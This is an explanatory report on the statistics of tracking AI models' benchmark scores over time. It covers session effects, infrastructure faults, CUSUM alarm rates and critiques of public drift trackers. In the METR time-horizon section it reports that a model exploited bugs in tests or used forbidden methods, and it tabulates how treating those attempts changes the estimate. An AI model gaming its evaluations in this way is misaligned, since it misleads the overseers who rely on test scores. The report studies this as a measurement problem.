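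The same researchers trained another 20 models, ten with different starting values and ten with the data in different orders. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between late checkpoints also tended to vary more between training runs (R² of 0.82 for starting values and 0.86 for data order). A developer can therefore compare late checkpoints to learn which benchmarks are sensitive to random variation in training, without doing extra training runs. The two kinds of variation may still differ in size. Scores on some benchmarks with little sampling noise, such as the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, varied a lot between checkpoints, so a small error bar from question sampling doesn't guarantee that a score will stay stable as training continues.

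### How long the scatter lasts

Scatter from updates stays in the score for several sessions, and the design effect works for groups of sessions as it does for groups of answers. Suppose sampling gives a session score a standard deviation of 3.4 points, each update adds a random offset with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the system updates every five sessions. Two sessions with the same version then have an intraclass correlation of

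2² / (2² + 3.4²) = 0.26,

and the design effect for five sessions is 1 + 4 × 0.26, or 2.0. Over ten sessions the average score has a standard deviation of 1.8 points. An evaluator who took the ten scores to be independent would calculate 1.2. In a running sum, an offset of two points adds up for five sessions in a row, much as a small real improvement would, and this makes false alarms more frequent.

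The example assumes that each update draws a new offset and discards the old one, which is reasonable if the developer retrains from the same starting model each time. If each update builds on the last, some of the old offset may carry over, and the score can move further from the baseline the longer the system runs. Neither Kirouane and Petrocheilos nor Heineman and colleagues followed a deployed system through a series of updates, so their results roughly indicate the size of the scatter but cannot show how it accumulates.

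### Is the scatter noise or a real change?

If a session's score is high only because of sampling noise, rerunning the probe set will usually show that the system has not improved. An offset from a model update remains when the probe set is rerun, because the model's parameters have changed.

If a developer wants to know what the version now in use can do, the offset is part of the answer. If the model from seed 43 had gone into a product, its users would have had a model that often failed to finish in the requested form, regardless of how the other two seeds turned out. Similarly, a version that gained a dangerous ability by chance during training has that ability until the next update, and a monitor should raise the alarm about it.

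A developer who asks whether continued learning is improving the system needs to treat the same offset as noise. Comparing one version before with one after then gives a sample of two, however many questions each has answered. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that detecting a true difference of 6.3 points between two training methods would take about 11 runs of each, and detecting a difference of 3.2 points would take about 40. A monitor cannot rerun a deployed system's history like that, but it can average scores over successive versions. Heineman and colleagues used small models' scores to predict which of two training datasets would give a larger model the higher average score over 30 tasks. Averaging the scores of each model's last few checkpoints raised the share of correct predictions from 68.9 to 71.3 percent.

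Following a trend and catching a new ability call for different treatment of the same scores. If only one of five versions has an ability, averaging over all five would shrink its effect on the score to a fifth of its size, which is helpful for following a trend but dangerous for catching a new ability. If a monitor instead treats every version separately, and harmless updates usually move the score by two points, a very precise test will correctly detect a change after almost every update. The developer therefore also has to decide how large a change warrants a reassessment.

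## In what sense are score errors heavy-tailed?

An outage that makes a third of a session's tasks fail lowers a score of 60 to about 40. People often call errors like this heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values occur more often than the normal curve predicts. The stricter mathematical definition requires the chance of exceeding x to fall more slowly than any exponential curve as x grows, and some distributions that meet it have infinite variance. A percentage score cannot be heavy-tailed in this sense because it stays between 0 and 100. All its moments (the averages of its powers) are therefore finite, and its standard deviation cannot exceed 50 points.

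But the limits of the scale still allow very extreme session scores. The example probe set has an average of 60 and a session standard deviation of 3.4 points, so a score of zero would be 17.6 standard deviations below the average.

### A few bad sessions

Statisticians call a distribution contaminated when most observations come from one source and a few come from another. Suppose that 95 percent of sessions follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that a fault lowers the other 5 percent by four standard deviations. The variance is then

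1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 4² = 1.76.

Kurtosis measures how much of the variance comes from rare, large deviations. It is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. It equals 3 for any normal distribution.

| | No bad sessions | 5 percent bad sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 1 | 1.76 |
| Kurtosis | 3 | 5.8 |
| Sessions more than 3 SD below the baseline | 1 in 741 | 1 in 23 |
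| Sessions more than 5 SD below the baseline | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 126 |

The last two rows use the standard deviation of the normal sessions. An evaluator who knew the mixture's true mean and standard deviation could set wider limits, but about one session in 47 would still fall more than three of those standard deviations below the mean.

On the example probe set, four standard deviations are 13.6 points. A fault has to ruin about 23 percent of the tasks to lower a score of 60 by that much.

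### Faults that many tasks share

A single task's score can change a lot from one run to the next. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office work in business software, one model scored 0.80 on an expense task in one run and 0.10 in another. If each task varies independently, a swing like that moves the average of 100 tasks by only 0.7 percentage points, so an extreme average usually requires a fault that affects many tasks at once.

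Faults are common in tests of agents. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *Benchmarks as Software* that roughly 27 percent of the raw trials in their Terminal-Bench data ended in infrastructure failures, such as sandbox crashes, authentication errors and provider interruptions. They removed these trials before analysing why agents fail. If a session lost that share of its tasks and they were scored as wrong, a system that averages 60 would score about 44. Failures would produce extreme scores only if they were concentrated in some sessions, and the paper does not report whether they were.

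Timeouts can come in bursts because a slow server delays every agent. In the same study, more than half of the failed trials ended in a timeout. The share ranged from 18 percent with Google's Gemini CLI harness to 68 percent with Anthropic's Claude Code. With so many runs ending at the deadline, a small delay could turn many passes into failures. Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives every task eight hours, and the strongest models now rarely or never run out of time.

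Memory limits can also end a run that would have succeeded. If the system kills a container as soon as it exceeds its guaranteed memory, a brief spike can end the run. Anthropic therefore recommends setting the kill limit above the guaranteed amount.

Tests of written answers also suffer technical failures. Epoch AI, a research organisation, ran open models on the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond through several providers. Some providers returned rate-limit errors or empty replies, and others cut answers off before the maximum length they advertised. A few answers ran past a ten-minute limit, and occasionally a model repeated itself until it ran out of tokens. In this experiment, Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and marked the answer wrong if it still failed. Before publishing its regular results, it resolves such errors except in extreme cases.

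Refusals are harder to classify. Most of the remaining errors in Terminal-Bench 4.0 are refusals and answers that exceed the token limit, and its maintainers removed two tasks because models refused them. If a provider added a safety filter that blocked all the security tasks in a probe set, the score would drop and stay down, and this would be a real decline for the system's users.

Faults can also raise a score. On one Terminal-Bench task, a broken environment left the grading program without the correct text to compare answers with, so it accepted wrong solutions. After the repair, the average pass rate fell from 53 to 37 percent.

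### Counting the failures

An evaluator has to decide whether a failed run counts as a wrong answer. *Group of Skills* (2026) excludes infrastructure failures but counts timeouts as failures. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) excludes no runs. In its Terminal-Bench runs, the grading tests timed out on the same five tasks at every effort level, so these timeouts added no noise to comparisons between levels.

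Leaving out failed runs can bias a score upwards. Suppose the example probe set, with 50 tasks at 95 percent and 50 at 25 percent, loses ten of its hard tasks to memory errors in one session. The expected score on the remaining 90 is 63.9, more than one standard deviation above the usual 60. Discarding all timeouts would also remove some successes, because agents sometimes finish the work but keep running until the deadline. Buchanan and colleagues found that 11.8 percent of graded timeouts passed.

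Rerunning the lost tasks keeps the mix of tasks the same, provided that the evaluator decides which errors qualify for a rerun before seeing the score. Otherwise, the evaluator may be tempted to look for faults only in sessions with disappointing scores.

### One bad session in a CUSUM

A CUSUM for declines adds −z − k to its sum at each session. With k = 0.5, a score five standard deviations below the mean adds 4.5 to the sum, which has a threshold of 5. On the example probe set, that score is 43. After a real decline of one standard deviation, the sum rises by only 0.5 per session on average, so one score of 43 adds as much as nine average sessions after such a decline.

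If the sum was at zero, the alarm does not sound immediately, but it will sound at the next session if that score is at least slightly more than one standard deviation low, which happens 16 percent of the time. Otherwise the sum drifts down by half a unit per session and takes about nine sessions to return to zero. Sometimes the sum is already above 0.5 when the fault occurs, and the alarm sounds at once. Across all these cases, one such session leads to a false alarm slightly more than half the time.

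The same session also resets the CUSUM for improvements to zero, whatever evidence it had accumulated. (Clipping extreme scores or replacing them with ranks limits both effects.)

### Looking for rare faults

A quantile plot compares a set of scores with a normal distribution. The evaluator sorts the session scores from lowest to highest and plots each one against the value expected at that position in a normal sample of the same size. Normally distributed scores lie close to a straight line, while a few bad sessions appear far below the line at its lower end. With 20 normally distributed scores, the lowest should be about 1.9 standard deviations below the mean, so a score four standard deviations below the mean stands out.

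The plot is more reliable than counting how many sample standard deviations a score lies from the sample mean, because a bad session increases the standard deviation used to judge it. No score in a set of n can be more than (n − 1)/√n sample standard deviations from the set's mean. For ten sessions the limit is 2.85, so a three-standard-deviation check would not flag even a score of zero.

A plot of past scores can't show a fault that hasn't happened yet. If 5 percent of sessions are bad, 36 percent of 20-session baselines and 21 percent of 30-session baselines will contain no bad session. After 30 clean sessions, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the rate of bad sessions is 9.5 percent. Lowering that limit to 1 percent would take 299 clean sessions, or almost six years of weekly testing.

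Logs of individual tasks provide more data, since 30 sessions of 100 tasks produce 3,000 records. Chen and colleagues mark unreadable tool calls and cut-off answers as wrong but record them separately. A log should also give the time of each failure, because 30 sandbox crashes spread over 30 sessions hardly affect the comparison between sessions, while 30 crashes in one session would lower a score of 60 by about 18 points. But even a detailed log contains few examples of a rare outage, so it is of little use for predicting how bad the next one will be.

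A model's own behavior may also cause a rise in one type of failure. According to Terminal-Bench, Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Opus 5, and had trouble staying within its output limit. An evaluator who dismissed every cut-off answer as a technical fault would miss this behavior.

### Length, cost and time

Some quantities that evaluators track, such as answer length, have no natural upper limit and can be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) collected 100 answers to each of 1,000 chat prompts. On average, a prompt's 99th-percentile answer length was 10.8 times its median, and the longest tenth of the answers contained 36 percent of the tokens.

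The paper also gives a theoretical reason. If an answer has the same probability p of ending at every token, the chance that it runs past n tokens is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−pn), which is an exponential tail. But some answers are much less likely to end than others. If the density of p near zero is c·p^(α−1), averaging over p gives

P(length > n) ≈ ∫ e^(−pn) · c·p^(α−1) dp = c·Γ(α) / n^α,

where Γ(α), the gamma function, is a constant for a given α. This power law falls more slowly than any exponential, and for α of 2 or less its variance is infinite. In practice, a token limit cuts off the longest answers. The limit keeps the average length finite, but it can also turn a long answer into a wrong one.

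The size of the tail depends on the prompt. In Wang, Qian and colleagues' *Robust Length Prediction* (2026), the longest answers to six example prompts, including mathematics and coding problems, were only two to four times the median length. Occasional long answers still shifted the mean noticeably, while the median stayed much steadier.

Agents' costs vary too. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that the most expensive run of a coding problem generally cost twice as much as the cheapest, and *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) cites earlier work in which the costs of identical runs differed by a factor of 30. If 99 runs cost a dollar each and one costs 30 dollars, the mean is $1.29 and the median is still a dollar. Completion times, such as those in *cua-speedrun*, also depend on the provider's server speed, even if the agent works in the same way.

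A bounded score can become unbounded when an analyst transforms it, for example by converting a success rate p to odds, p/(1 − p). A rise from 60 to 62 percent increases the odds from 1.5 to 1.6, but a rise from 97 to 99 percent increases them from 32 to 99, and at 100 percent they are infinite.

### From 11 hours to 270

METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, converts task scores into a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. It fits the curve

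log-odds of success = β(log h − log t),

where t is the length of the task, h the time horizon and β the steepness of the curve. Written as a straight line in log t, the curve has an intercept of a = β log h, so log h = a/β. When the data barely determine β, values near zero are plausible and h can be enormous. This happens when a model succeeds on most of the tasks, including the long ones, because the point where it would fail half the time then lies near or beyond the end of the test.

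In January 2026, METR wrote that its 95 percent intervals had usually extended about a factor of two in each direction. For Claude Opus 4.5, the estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR then increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which tightened the intervals for recent models.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in the test or used forbidden methods more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. In June 2026, METR reported the model's results under three ways of counting those attempts.

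| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks needed to find where the model begins to fail. The upper limit, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work and 160 times the estimate. The lower limit is about a fifth of the estimate, so the interval is lopsided even on a logarithmic scale. METR does not regard the estimate or either limit as a robust measurement.

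Failures on easy tasks can distort the estimate as well. In March 2026, METR replaced all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with successes. The estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered record was strictly better. The fitted curve gives failure on a very easy task almost no probability, so even a few such failures flatten it and move the 50 percent point towards longer tasks. A sandbox crash on a one-minute task could therefore increase a strong model's estimated time horizon. Anyone monitoring time horizons should check for faults after surprisingly good results as well as bad ones.

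## How many false alarms does this noise cause, and how many changes does it hide?

A CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 gives a false alarm about once every 930 sessions if the evaluator divides by the right standard deviation. If the true standard deviation is 1.5 times the one the evaluator uses, it gives a false alarm about once every 72 sessions. With weekly sessions, that is a false alarm every 17 months or so instead of every 18 years.

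### Siegmund's approximation

Published tables cover only a few values of k and h. The statistician David Siegmund derived an approximation that works for others. For a one-sided CUSUM on independent, normally distributed scores, when nothing has changed,

average run length ≈ (exp(2kb) − 2kb − 1) / (2k²), where b = h + 1.166.

The 1.166 allows for overshoot, since the sum moves in jumps and usually lands past the threshold when it crosses. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, both b and 2kb equal 6.166, and the formula gives (476.3 − 6.2 − 1) / 0.5, or 938 sessions, compared with 931 in SAS's table.

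k and h are measured in standard deviations, so an error in the standard deviation changes both. If an evaluator assumes a standard deviation of 4.9 points when the true value is 7.35, the allowance of 2.45 points is k = 0.333 true standard deviations and the threshold of 24.5 points is h = 3.33. The formula then gives a run length of 72 sessions. The run length falls so fast because it depends exponentially on 2kb, which drops from 6.2 to 3.0.

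A similar formula gives the detection delay. If the system improves by d true standard deviations, let Δ = d − k. Then

average delay ≈ (exp(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²),

or simply b² when Δ is zero. The table applies both formulas to an evaluator who always uses k = 0.5 and h = 5.

| True SD ÷ assumed SD | Sessions to a false alarm | Sessions to detect a gain of one assumed SD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 billion | 10.7 |
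| 0.71 | 115,000 | 10.6 |
| 1 | 938 | 10.3 |
| 1.5 | 72 | 9.2 |
| 2 | 27 | 7.9 |

The false-alarm column varies by a factor of almost 100 million, while the delay barely changes. An evaluator who underestimates the noise therefore gets many more false alarms and detects real changes only slightly sooner.

### More answers, more false alarms

In the 400-item example, if the system has a 60 percent chance of answering each item correctly, sampling alone gives the score a standard deviation of 2.45 points. A session effect of 1.5 points raises it to 2.87. An evaluator who ignores the session effect and scales the CUSUM to 2.45 gets a false alarm about once every 270 sessions.

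The evaluator might try to fix this by collecting more answers. The table shows what happens.

| Answers per item | SD assumed (sampling only) | True SD | Sessions to a false alarm | Sessions to detect a 2.45-point gain, if scaled to the true SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.45 points | 2.87 points | 267 | 13.5 |
| 3 | 1.41 points | 2.06 points | 82 | 7.9 |
| 10 | 0.77 points | 1.69 points | 22 | 5.9 |
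| 100 | 0.24 points | 1.52 points | 4 | 5.1 |

With ten answers per item, false alarms come every 22 sessions. The extra answers make the score more precise, but they shrink the assumed error much faster than the true error, because the assumed error leaves out the session effect. That effect makes up 27 percent of the variance with one answer per item and 79 percent with ten. As the assumed error approaches zero, the chart signals at the first session above the baseline, which happens every second session on average.

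The last column shows that more answers still help. With the right scale, going from one answer to ten cuts the delay by more than half, but going from ten to 100 shortens it by less than one session, because at ten answers almost all the remaining noise is the session effect.

### Errors that last more than one session

Server faults and model updates can affect several sessions in a row. The simplest model for this is first-order autocorrelation, in which each session's error is a fraction r of the previous one plus something new. Errors one session apart then have a correlation of r, errors two sessions apart r², and so on. Each session contributes its own variance σ² to a long sum, plus its covariances with the sessions on either side:

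σ² (1 + 2r + 2r² + 2r³ + …) = σ² (1 + r) / (1 − r).

This is the long-run variance, which matters more than the variance of a single score because a CUSUM adds up scores over time. It is 1.5 times the single-score variance at r = 0.2, 1.9 times at r = 0.3, and three times at r = 0.5. Using its square root as the true standard deviation in Siegmund's formula gives run lengths of about 200, 110 and 42 sessions instead of 938. These figures are rough because the formula assumes independent steps.

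Often only the session effect carries over from one session to the next, and the sampling noise is new each time. If the 1.5-point session effect in the 400-item example has an autocorrelation of 0.5, the long-run variance is 6 + 3 × 2.25, or 12.75 squared points. The run length then falls from about 270 sessions to about 80 with one answer per item, and from 22 to about 9 with ten answers per item.

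An evaluator could easily miss this correlation, even though it makes false alarms three times as frequent. With one answer per item, independent sampling noise dilutes it, so successive scores have a correlation of only 0.14. An estimate of that correlation from a year of weekly tests, or about 50 sessions, also has a standard error of about 0.14.

### Error bars that are too wide

On a fixed probe set, the binomial formula causes the opposite error because it overstates the noise. For Zhou's median model, the session standard deviation was about half the binomial figure. With a score of 60 percent on 100 items, that means 2.45 points instead of 4.9.

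If this system improves by 2.45 points, an evaluator who scales to 4.9 will miss the change for a long time. The allowance is also 2.45, so it cancels the improvement, and the sum moves only because of noise. By the formula, an alarm takes (10 + 1.166)², or about 125 sessions, compared with about 10 if the scale were right. The run-length table gives 38 sessions for a system whose noise really is 4.9 points. The quieter system takes longer to set off the alarm here because its smaller random swings take longer to carry the sum over the threshold.

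Errors that overstate the noise can also offset errors that understate it. Suppose half of the 400 items have a 95 percent chance of success and half have 25 percent. With the 1.5-point session effect, the true standard deviation is 2.28 points. The binomial formula gives 2.45, and a CUSUM scaled to it has a comfortable run length of about 1,950 sessions, but only because the errors happen to nearly cancel. If the evaluator collects ten answers per item and treats them as 4,000 independent answers, the run length falls to about 25 sessions.

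### Testing at 5 percent every day

An evaluator who compares every day's score with a fixed baseline at the 5 percent significance level should expect about 18 false alarms a year, even with accurate error bars.

Pooling all the scores collected so far slows the buildup of false alarms, because today's test uses mostly the same data as yesterday's, but it does not stop it. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated in 1969 that the chance of at least one false positive is 19 percent after 10 tests of accumulating data and 37 percent after 100, and that chance approaches 100 percent as testing continues. Tests on a rolling window, like the one in *Who Drifted*, drop old data, which creates new opportunities for false positives.

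The usual quick fix is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests. For 365 daily tests, this almost doubles the smallest difference from the baseline that counts as significant, from 1.96 to 3.8 standard deviations. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (2026), a comparison of methods for detecting changes in data, found that under continuous monitoring the correction reduced false positives but often made the detectors miss more real changes.

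### MarginLab's 50 coding tasks

According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, the independent group MarginLab runs Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code every day on 50 tasks from SWE-Bench-Pro, a software engineering benchmark. It counts changes as significant if they exceed 13.8 points in the daily results (50 cases), 4.8 in the weekly results (350) or 2.3 in the monthly results (1,400).

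MarginLab treats each test as an independent right-or-wrong draw and computes 95 percent intervals for all three periods, according to a commenter who quoted the method in a Hacker News discussion copied on frontpage. For a pass rate of 55 percent, the binomial formula gives 13.8, 5.2 and 2.6 points, close to the published thresholds.

The method counts repeated tasks as new ones. If the 50 tasks are the same every day, as the descriptions suggest, the 1,400 cases in a month are 28 attempts at each task. The thresholds are then too wide for comparing one month with another. If sampling makes up half the binomial variance, as Wang's fitted curve predicts, the daily score has a standard deviation of 5.0 points, not 7.0. The monthly margin is also much too narrow for judging how well the agent would do on other coding tasks, because the choice of 50 tasks alone gives a margin of almost 10 points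 either way, however many times the agent repeats them.

The wide thresholds partly make up for the repeated testing. With exact 5 percent thresholds, the daily test alone would produce 18 false alarms a year. With the wider thresholds, it produces about two if the true standard deviation is 5.0 points. But the wider thresholds also make the daily test likely to miss real changes. A lasting five-point decline would cross the daily threshold on only about 4 percent of days, or 11 percent if the full binomial variance applies. With a standard deviation of 5.0 points, the decline would cross the weekly threshold about half the time and, once it had lasted the whole month, the monthly threshold almost always. These figures ignore error in the baseline. MarginLab's developer has acknowledged that the daily intervals are too wide to be very useful and has said that more tasks would be expensive.

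The method does not account for session effects. The monthly threshold leaves some room for them, again because it includes item noise. It can cover a daily session effect of up to about 3.7 points if each day's effect is independent, or up to about 2.1 points if the effects have a day-to-day autocorrelation of 0.5.

Changes to Claude Code itself last longer than a day. Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* quotes MarginLab as always using the latest release, so the scores reflect every update to the harness. This is reasonable for users, who get the same updates, but it means a decline in the score could come from the harness rather than the model.

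In January 2026, the person who posted the tracker to Hacker News pointed to a significant drop of about 4 points over the previous month. A member of the Claude Code team replied that Anthropic had introduced a harness fault on January 26 and removed it on January 28. That fault can hardly explain the whole drop, because a three-day fault would have to lower the daily score by about 37 points to lower a 28-day average by 4.

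One of the creators of SWE-bench, an older benchmark of the same kind, recommended in the thread that MarginLab use 300 tasks and run them five or ten times a day, partly because overloaded servers can change the score. That would cost 30 to 60 times as much and reduce the sampling noise to less than a point. Session effects would then probably be the larger error, so spreading the runs over the day would help. Another commenter objected that if a busy server makes the agent worse, the tracker ought to detect it. The objection is fair for a user, but someone asking whether Anthropic has changed the model would still have to treat server load as noise.

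### AI Stupid Level's detectors

The website AI Stupid Level gives models the same coding tasks every four hours and tests their reasoning and tool use once a day. It detects declines with a Page-Hinkley test, a close relative of the CUSUM. Each day, according to the site's *How we test AI models and detect drift*, the detector subtracts the new score and a tolerance of one point from the running mean of the scores since the last reset, then adds the result to a sum. It signals a decline when the sum has risen more than 30 points above its lowest value.

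The CUSUM parameters are k = 1 point and h = 30 points. AI Stupid Level has simulated the false-alarm rate, so its results can be compared with Siegmund's formula.

| Day-to-day SD | k, in SDs | h, in SDs | False alarms by the formula | False alarms in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 points | 0.67 | 20 | 1 in 2 trillion days | None in 44,000 days |
| 3 points | 0.33 | 10 | 1 in 7,700 days | 1 in about 4,400 days |
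| 5 points | 0.2 | 6 | 1 in 171 days | 1 in about 180 days |

The difference in the middle row is not surprising. At one alarm per 4,400 days, that simulation would have produced only about ten alarms if it also covered 44,000 days, and the formula ignores the error in the running mean.

The match suggests that the simulated days were independent, and the methodology does not discuss correlation between days. With an autocorrelation of 0.3, the formula's run length drops from 7,700 days to about 490 for a model with a standard deviation of 3 points. It would still be about 28,000 days for the median model on the reasoning tests, whose standard deviation is 2.0 points. AI Stupid Level chose the settings by trying different values on its past scores, according to its page *AI drift detection & LLM degradation monitoring*, so real correlations may have had some influence on the choice.

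A bigger weakness is that every model has the same threshold in points. On tool use, the day-to-day standard deviation is 3.9 points for the median model but ranges from 2.1 to 7.2 across models. By the formula, the 30-point threshold would give a false alarm every 670 days at 3.9 points and every 50 days at 7.2. AI Stupid Level therefore uses a stricter rule for tool use, under which the sum must exceed 50 points for three days in a row. In its simulations, this rule catches a lasting three-point decline within 30 days less than half the time.

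The running mean can also hide a change, because it gradually absorbs the lower scores. If a score falls by D points after N days, the gap between it and the running mean shrinks to D × N/(N + m) after another m days. Suppose the score falls by 3 points when the detector has just reached its minimum of ten daily results. After 20 days, the gap has shrunk to the one-point tolerance, and the sum has gained only about 12 of the 30 points it needs. Without help from noise, the detector never fires. It would need about 24 days of earlier scores to detect a three-point fall and about 80 to detect a two-point fall. Whenever AI Stupid Level changes its tests, the detectors start again with no history. On November 8, 2026, none of its 75 detectors had fired, which is consistent with a low false-alarm rate but also with small declines that the running means had absorbed.

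AI Stupid Level calculates the error bars on its leaderboard from the spread of the last five runs. This avoids MarginLab's main problem, because task difficulty cancels out and the error bars include session effects that vary between runs. But five coding runs cover only 16 hours, so a server fault that lasts two days shifts all five together and adds nothing to their spread. According to AI Stupid Level's *asl public benchmark methodology 2026* (2026), the prompt wording also varies between batches of tests, with every model in a batch getting the same version. Comparisons between models therefore stay fair, but the changes in wording add a session effect to each model's own series.

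Simpler rules on the same site are more prone to false alarms from repeated testing. Subscribers can get an email when a model's coding score is at least 5 points below its score a week earlier. If single scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, which is typical for coding on the site, an unchanged model would meet that condition in about 4 percent of comparisons. Checking once a day would produce about 14 false emails a year for each model.

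AI Stupid Level also has an hourly test for sudden collapses. It compares each model's scores on two simple problems over the last 6 hours and the last 24 hours with its scores from the previous week, and reports a collapse if the score has fallen by at least 12 points with p below 0.01. For 25 models, that makes 1,200 significance tests a day. The 12-point minimum is essential because the significance threshold alone would produce about six false alarms a day if the p-values are two-sided. An earlier version reported any 10 percent fall in a 24-hour average, without a significance test, on answers cut off at 500 tokens. In September 2026, AI Stupid Level retracted all 446 incidents that version had reported.

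### GardenBench's daily rankings

*GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) describes a daily test of about 105 everyday tasks, such as identifying birds, solving ciphers and reading transit maps, with one attempt at each. It reports results for August 17 to 31, 2026, with most models tested daily and the most expensive ones less often. The paper gives no error bars or significance tests, so it doesn't treat repeated tasks as new or allow for session effects. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues read the daily fluctuations as a sign that models may both improve and get worse after release.

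Sampling noise could easily produce these fluctuations. For a model that averages 73 percent on 105 tasks, the binomial standard error is 4.3 points. If half of that variance comes from sampling, the score still has a standard deviation of about 3 points when the same tasks are rerun. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 73 percent and GPT-5.5 averaged 72, and according to the paper they swapped places between test days. If the true gap is one point and each score has a standard deviation of 3 points, the weaker model would score higher about 40 percent of the time.

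The two DeepSeek models had the largest swings. They cannot process images, so they took only the four text-based groups of tasks, 35 tasks in all, and fewer tasks mean more noise. GardenBench also gives each group equal weight, and one of the four has only five questions, so a single different answer there moves a text-only model's score by 5 points. The same group includes a question about today's date, whose correct answer changes every day.

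In a trial run in July, GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell between July 26 and 27. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues also suggest that a change to the model, which OpenAI announced on July 29, may have caused this fall. But the July 26 score was the model's highest of the trial, and the best of nine scores from an unchanged system is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above its mean, or 4.5 points here. We should therefore expect a lower score the next day even if the model had not changed.

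Other errors can affect a whole day's run. GardenBench marks an answer wrong if it takes more than five minutes, and Kimi K2.6 ran out of time on 8 percent of tasks. A slow server could therefore make it fail many tasks in the same run. Running the test at 2 a.m. every day removes most of the variation in server traffic by time of day, but traffic can still differ from one day to the next.

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart could use the same data to signal a decline. For a model tested daily, with a standard deviation of about 3 points, a chart with k = 0.5 and h = 5 would detect a lasting five-point fall in about five days on average. If the daily scores are independent, it would falsely signal a decline about once every 930 days.

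## What noise model fits repeated scores, and how is it estimated?

To scale a CUSUM correctly, an evaluator needs to know how much an unchanged system's score varies between sessions and whether errors carry over from one session to the next. A noise model splits this variation into sources. The simplest model has only one source, and each refinement corrects a fault in the previous one.

### From one coin to many

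The binomial model assumes that each of the n answers in a session is independent and has the same probability of being correct. For 400 items and a 60 percent probability, it gives the standard deviation of 2.45 percentage points used in earlier examples.

The binomial formula overstates the noise on a fixed probe set. The next model corrects this by giving each item i its own probability p_i. If p_i is 95 percent for half of the 400 items and 25 percent for the other half, the standard deviation falls to 1.7 points.

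Two sets of questions with the same average score can therefore need different error bars. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, analyzes 22 models on three benchmarks. A group of models averaged about 83 percent on word problems about simple tables and about the same on judging whether arguments are logically valid. Their results were more consistent on individual table questions than on individual logic questions, so a monitor built from the table questions would have less sampling noise.

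Estimating each p_i separately works badly with few answers per item. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) starts from a prior distribution for each item's outcomes and updates it with the observed answers, which gives an estimate and an interval by a simple formula. With a flat prior, an item that the system solves five times out of five gets an estimated success rate of 6/7, or 86 percent. This is cautious for one item, but across many items it can overstate the noise. If a system always solved or always failed each of 100 items, flat priors would imply a session standard deviation of 3.3 points after five runs, when the true value is zero. A prior based on earlier evidence, which the paper also allows, would reduce the error.

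### Adding a session effect

Both models still assume that answers within a session are independent. The beta-binomial model drops this assumption by drawing a new success probability q_t for each session t:

q_t ~ Beta(α, β), and number right in session t ~ Binomial(n, q_t).

The average of q_t is μ = α/(α + β), and the intraclass correlation is ρ = 1/(α + β + 1). The score's variance is then

[μ(1 − μ)/n] × [1 + (n − 1)ρ],

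which is the binomial variance multiplied by the design effect. A session effect of 1.55 points at 60 percent accuracy corresponds to α = 598 and β = 398.

The beta-binomial model also ignores differences between items, so its variance cannot be less than the binomial variance. On the 400 items with success rates of 95 and 25 percent, the true standard deviation is 2.3 points with a session effect of 1.5 points included, which is still below the binomial value. A beta-binomial fit would therefore usually estimate the session effect at or near zero.

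### The hierarchical logistic model

A hierarchical model keeps both the items and the sessions. Let y be the mark, 1 or 0, for one answer to item i in session t, asked with template j. Then

y ~ Bernoulli(p_ijt)

log[ p_ijt / (1 − p_ijt) ] = μ + u_i + v_j + s_t

u_i ~ Normal(0, σ_u²), v_j ~ Normal(0, σ_v²), s_t ~ Normal(0, σ_s²).

The symbols are as follows:

- p_ijt is the chance that the answer is right. The logarithm on the left is its log-odds, which can take any value, so the terms on the right can add up freely without pushing p_ijt outside the range from 0 to 1.
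- μ is the log-odds for an average item, template and session.
- u_i is how much easier item i is than average.
- v_j is how much template j helps or hurts.
- s_t is the session effect, which all the answers in session t share.
- σ_u, σ_v and σ_s are the standard deviations of these effects.

Sampling noise has no symbol of its own because it comes from the Bernoulli draw, a coin flip with probability p_ijt.

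The model is called hierarchical because it estimates the spread of the item effects, σ_u, along with the effects themselves. Estimating the spread fixes the problem with flat priors. If most items are very easy or very hard, σ_u is large, and under the model an item with five successes in five attempts probably has a success rate near 100 percent.

A small session effect s, measured on the log-odds scale, changes an item's chance of success p by about p(1 − p)s. An effect of 0.065 raises p by about 1.55 percentage points for an item at 60 percent, 1.2 points for one at 25 percent and 0.3 points for one at 95 percent.

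Engineers use similar models for field trials. Mobility Engineering's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* explains that in defence testing, a term for each day can account for day-to-day variation in a system's performance and still allow conclusions about days without tests.

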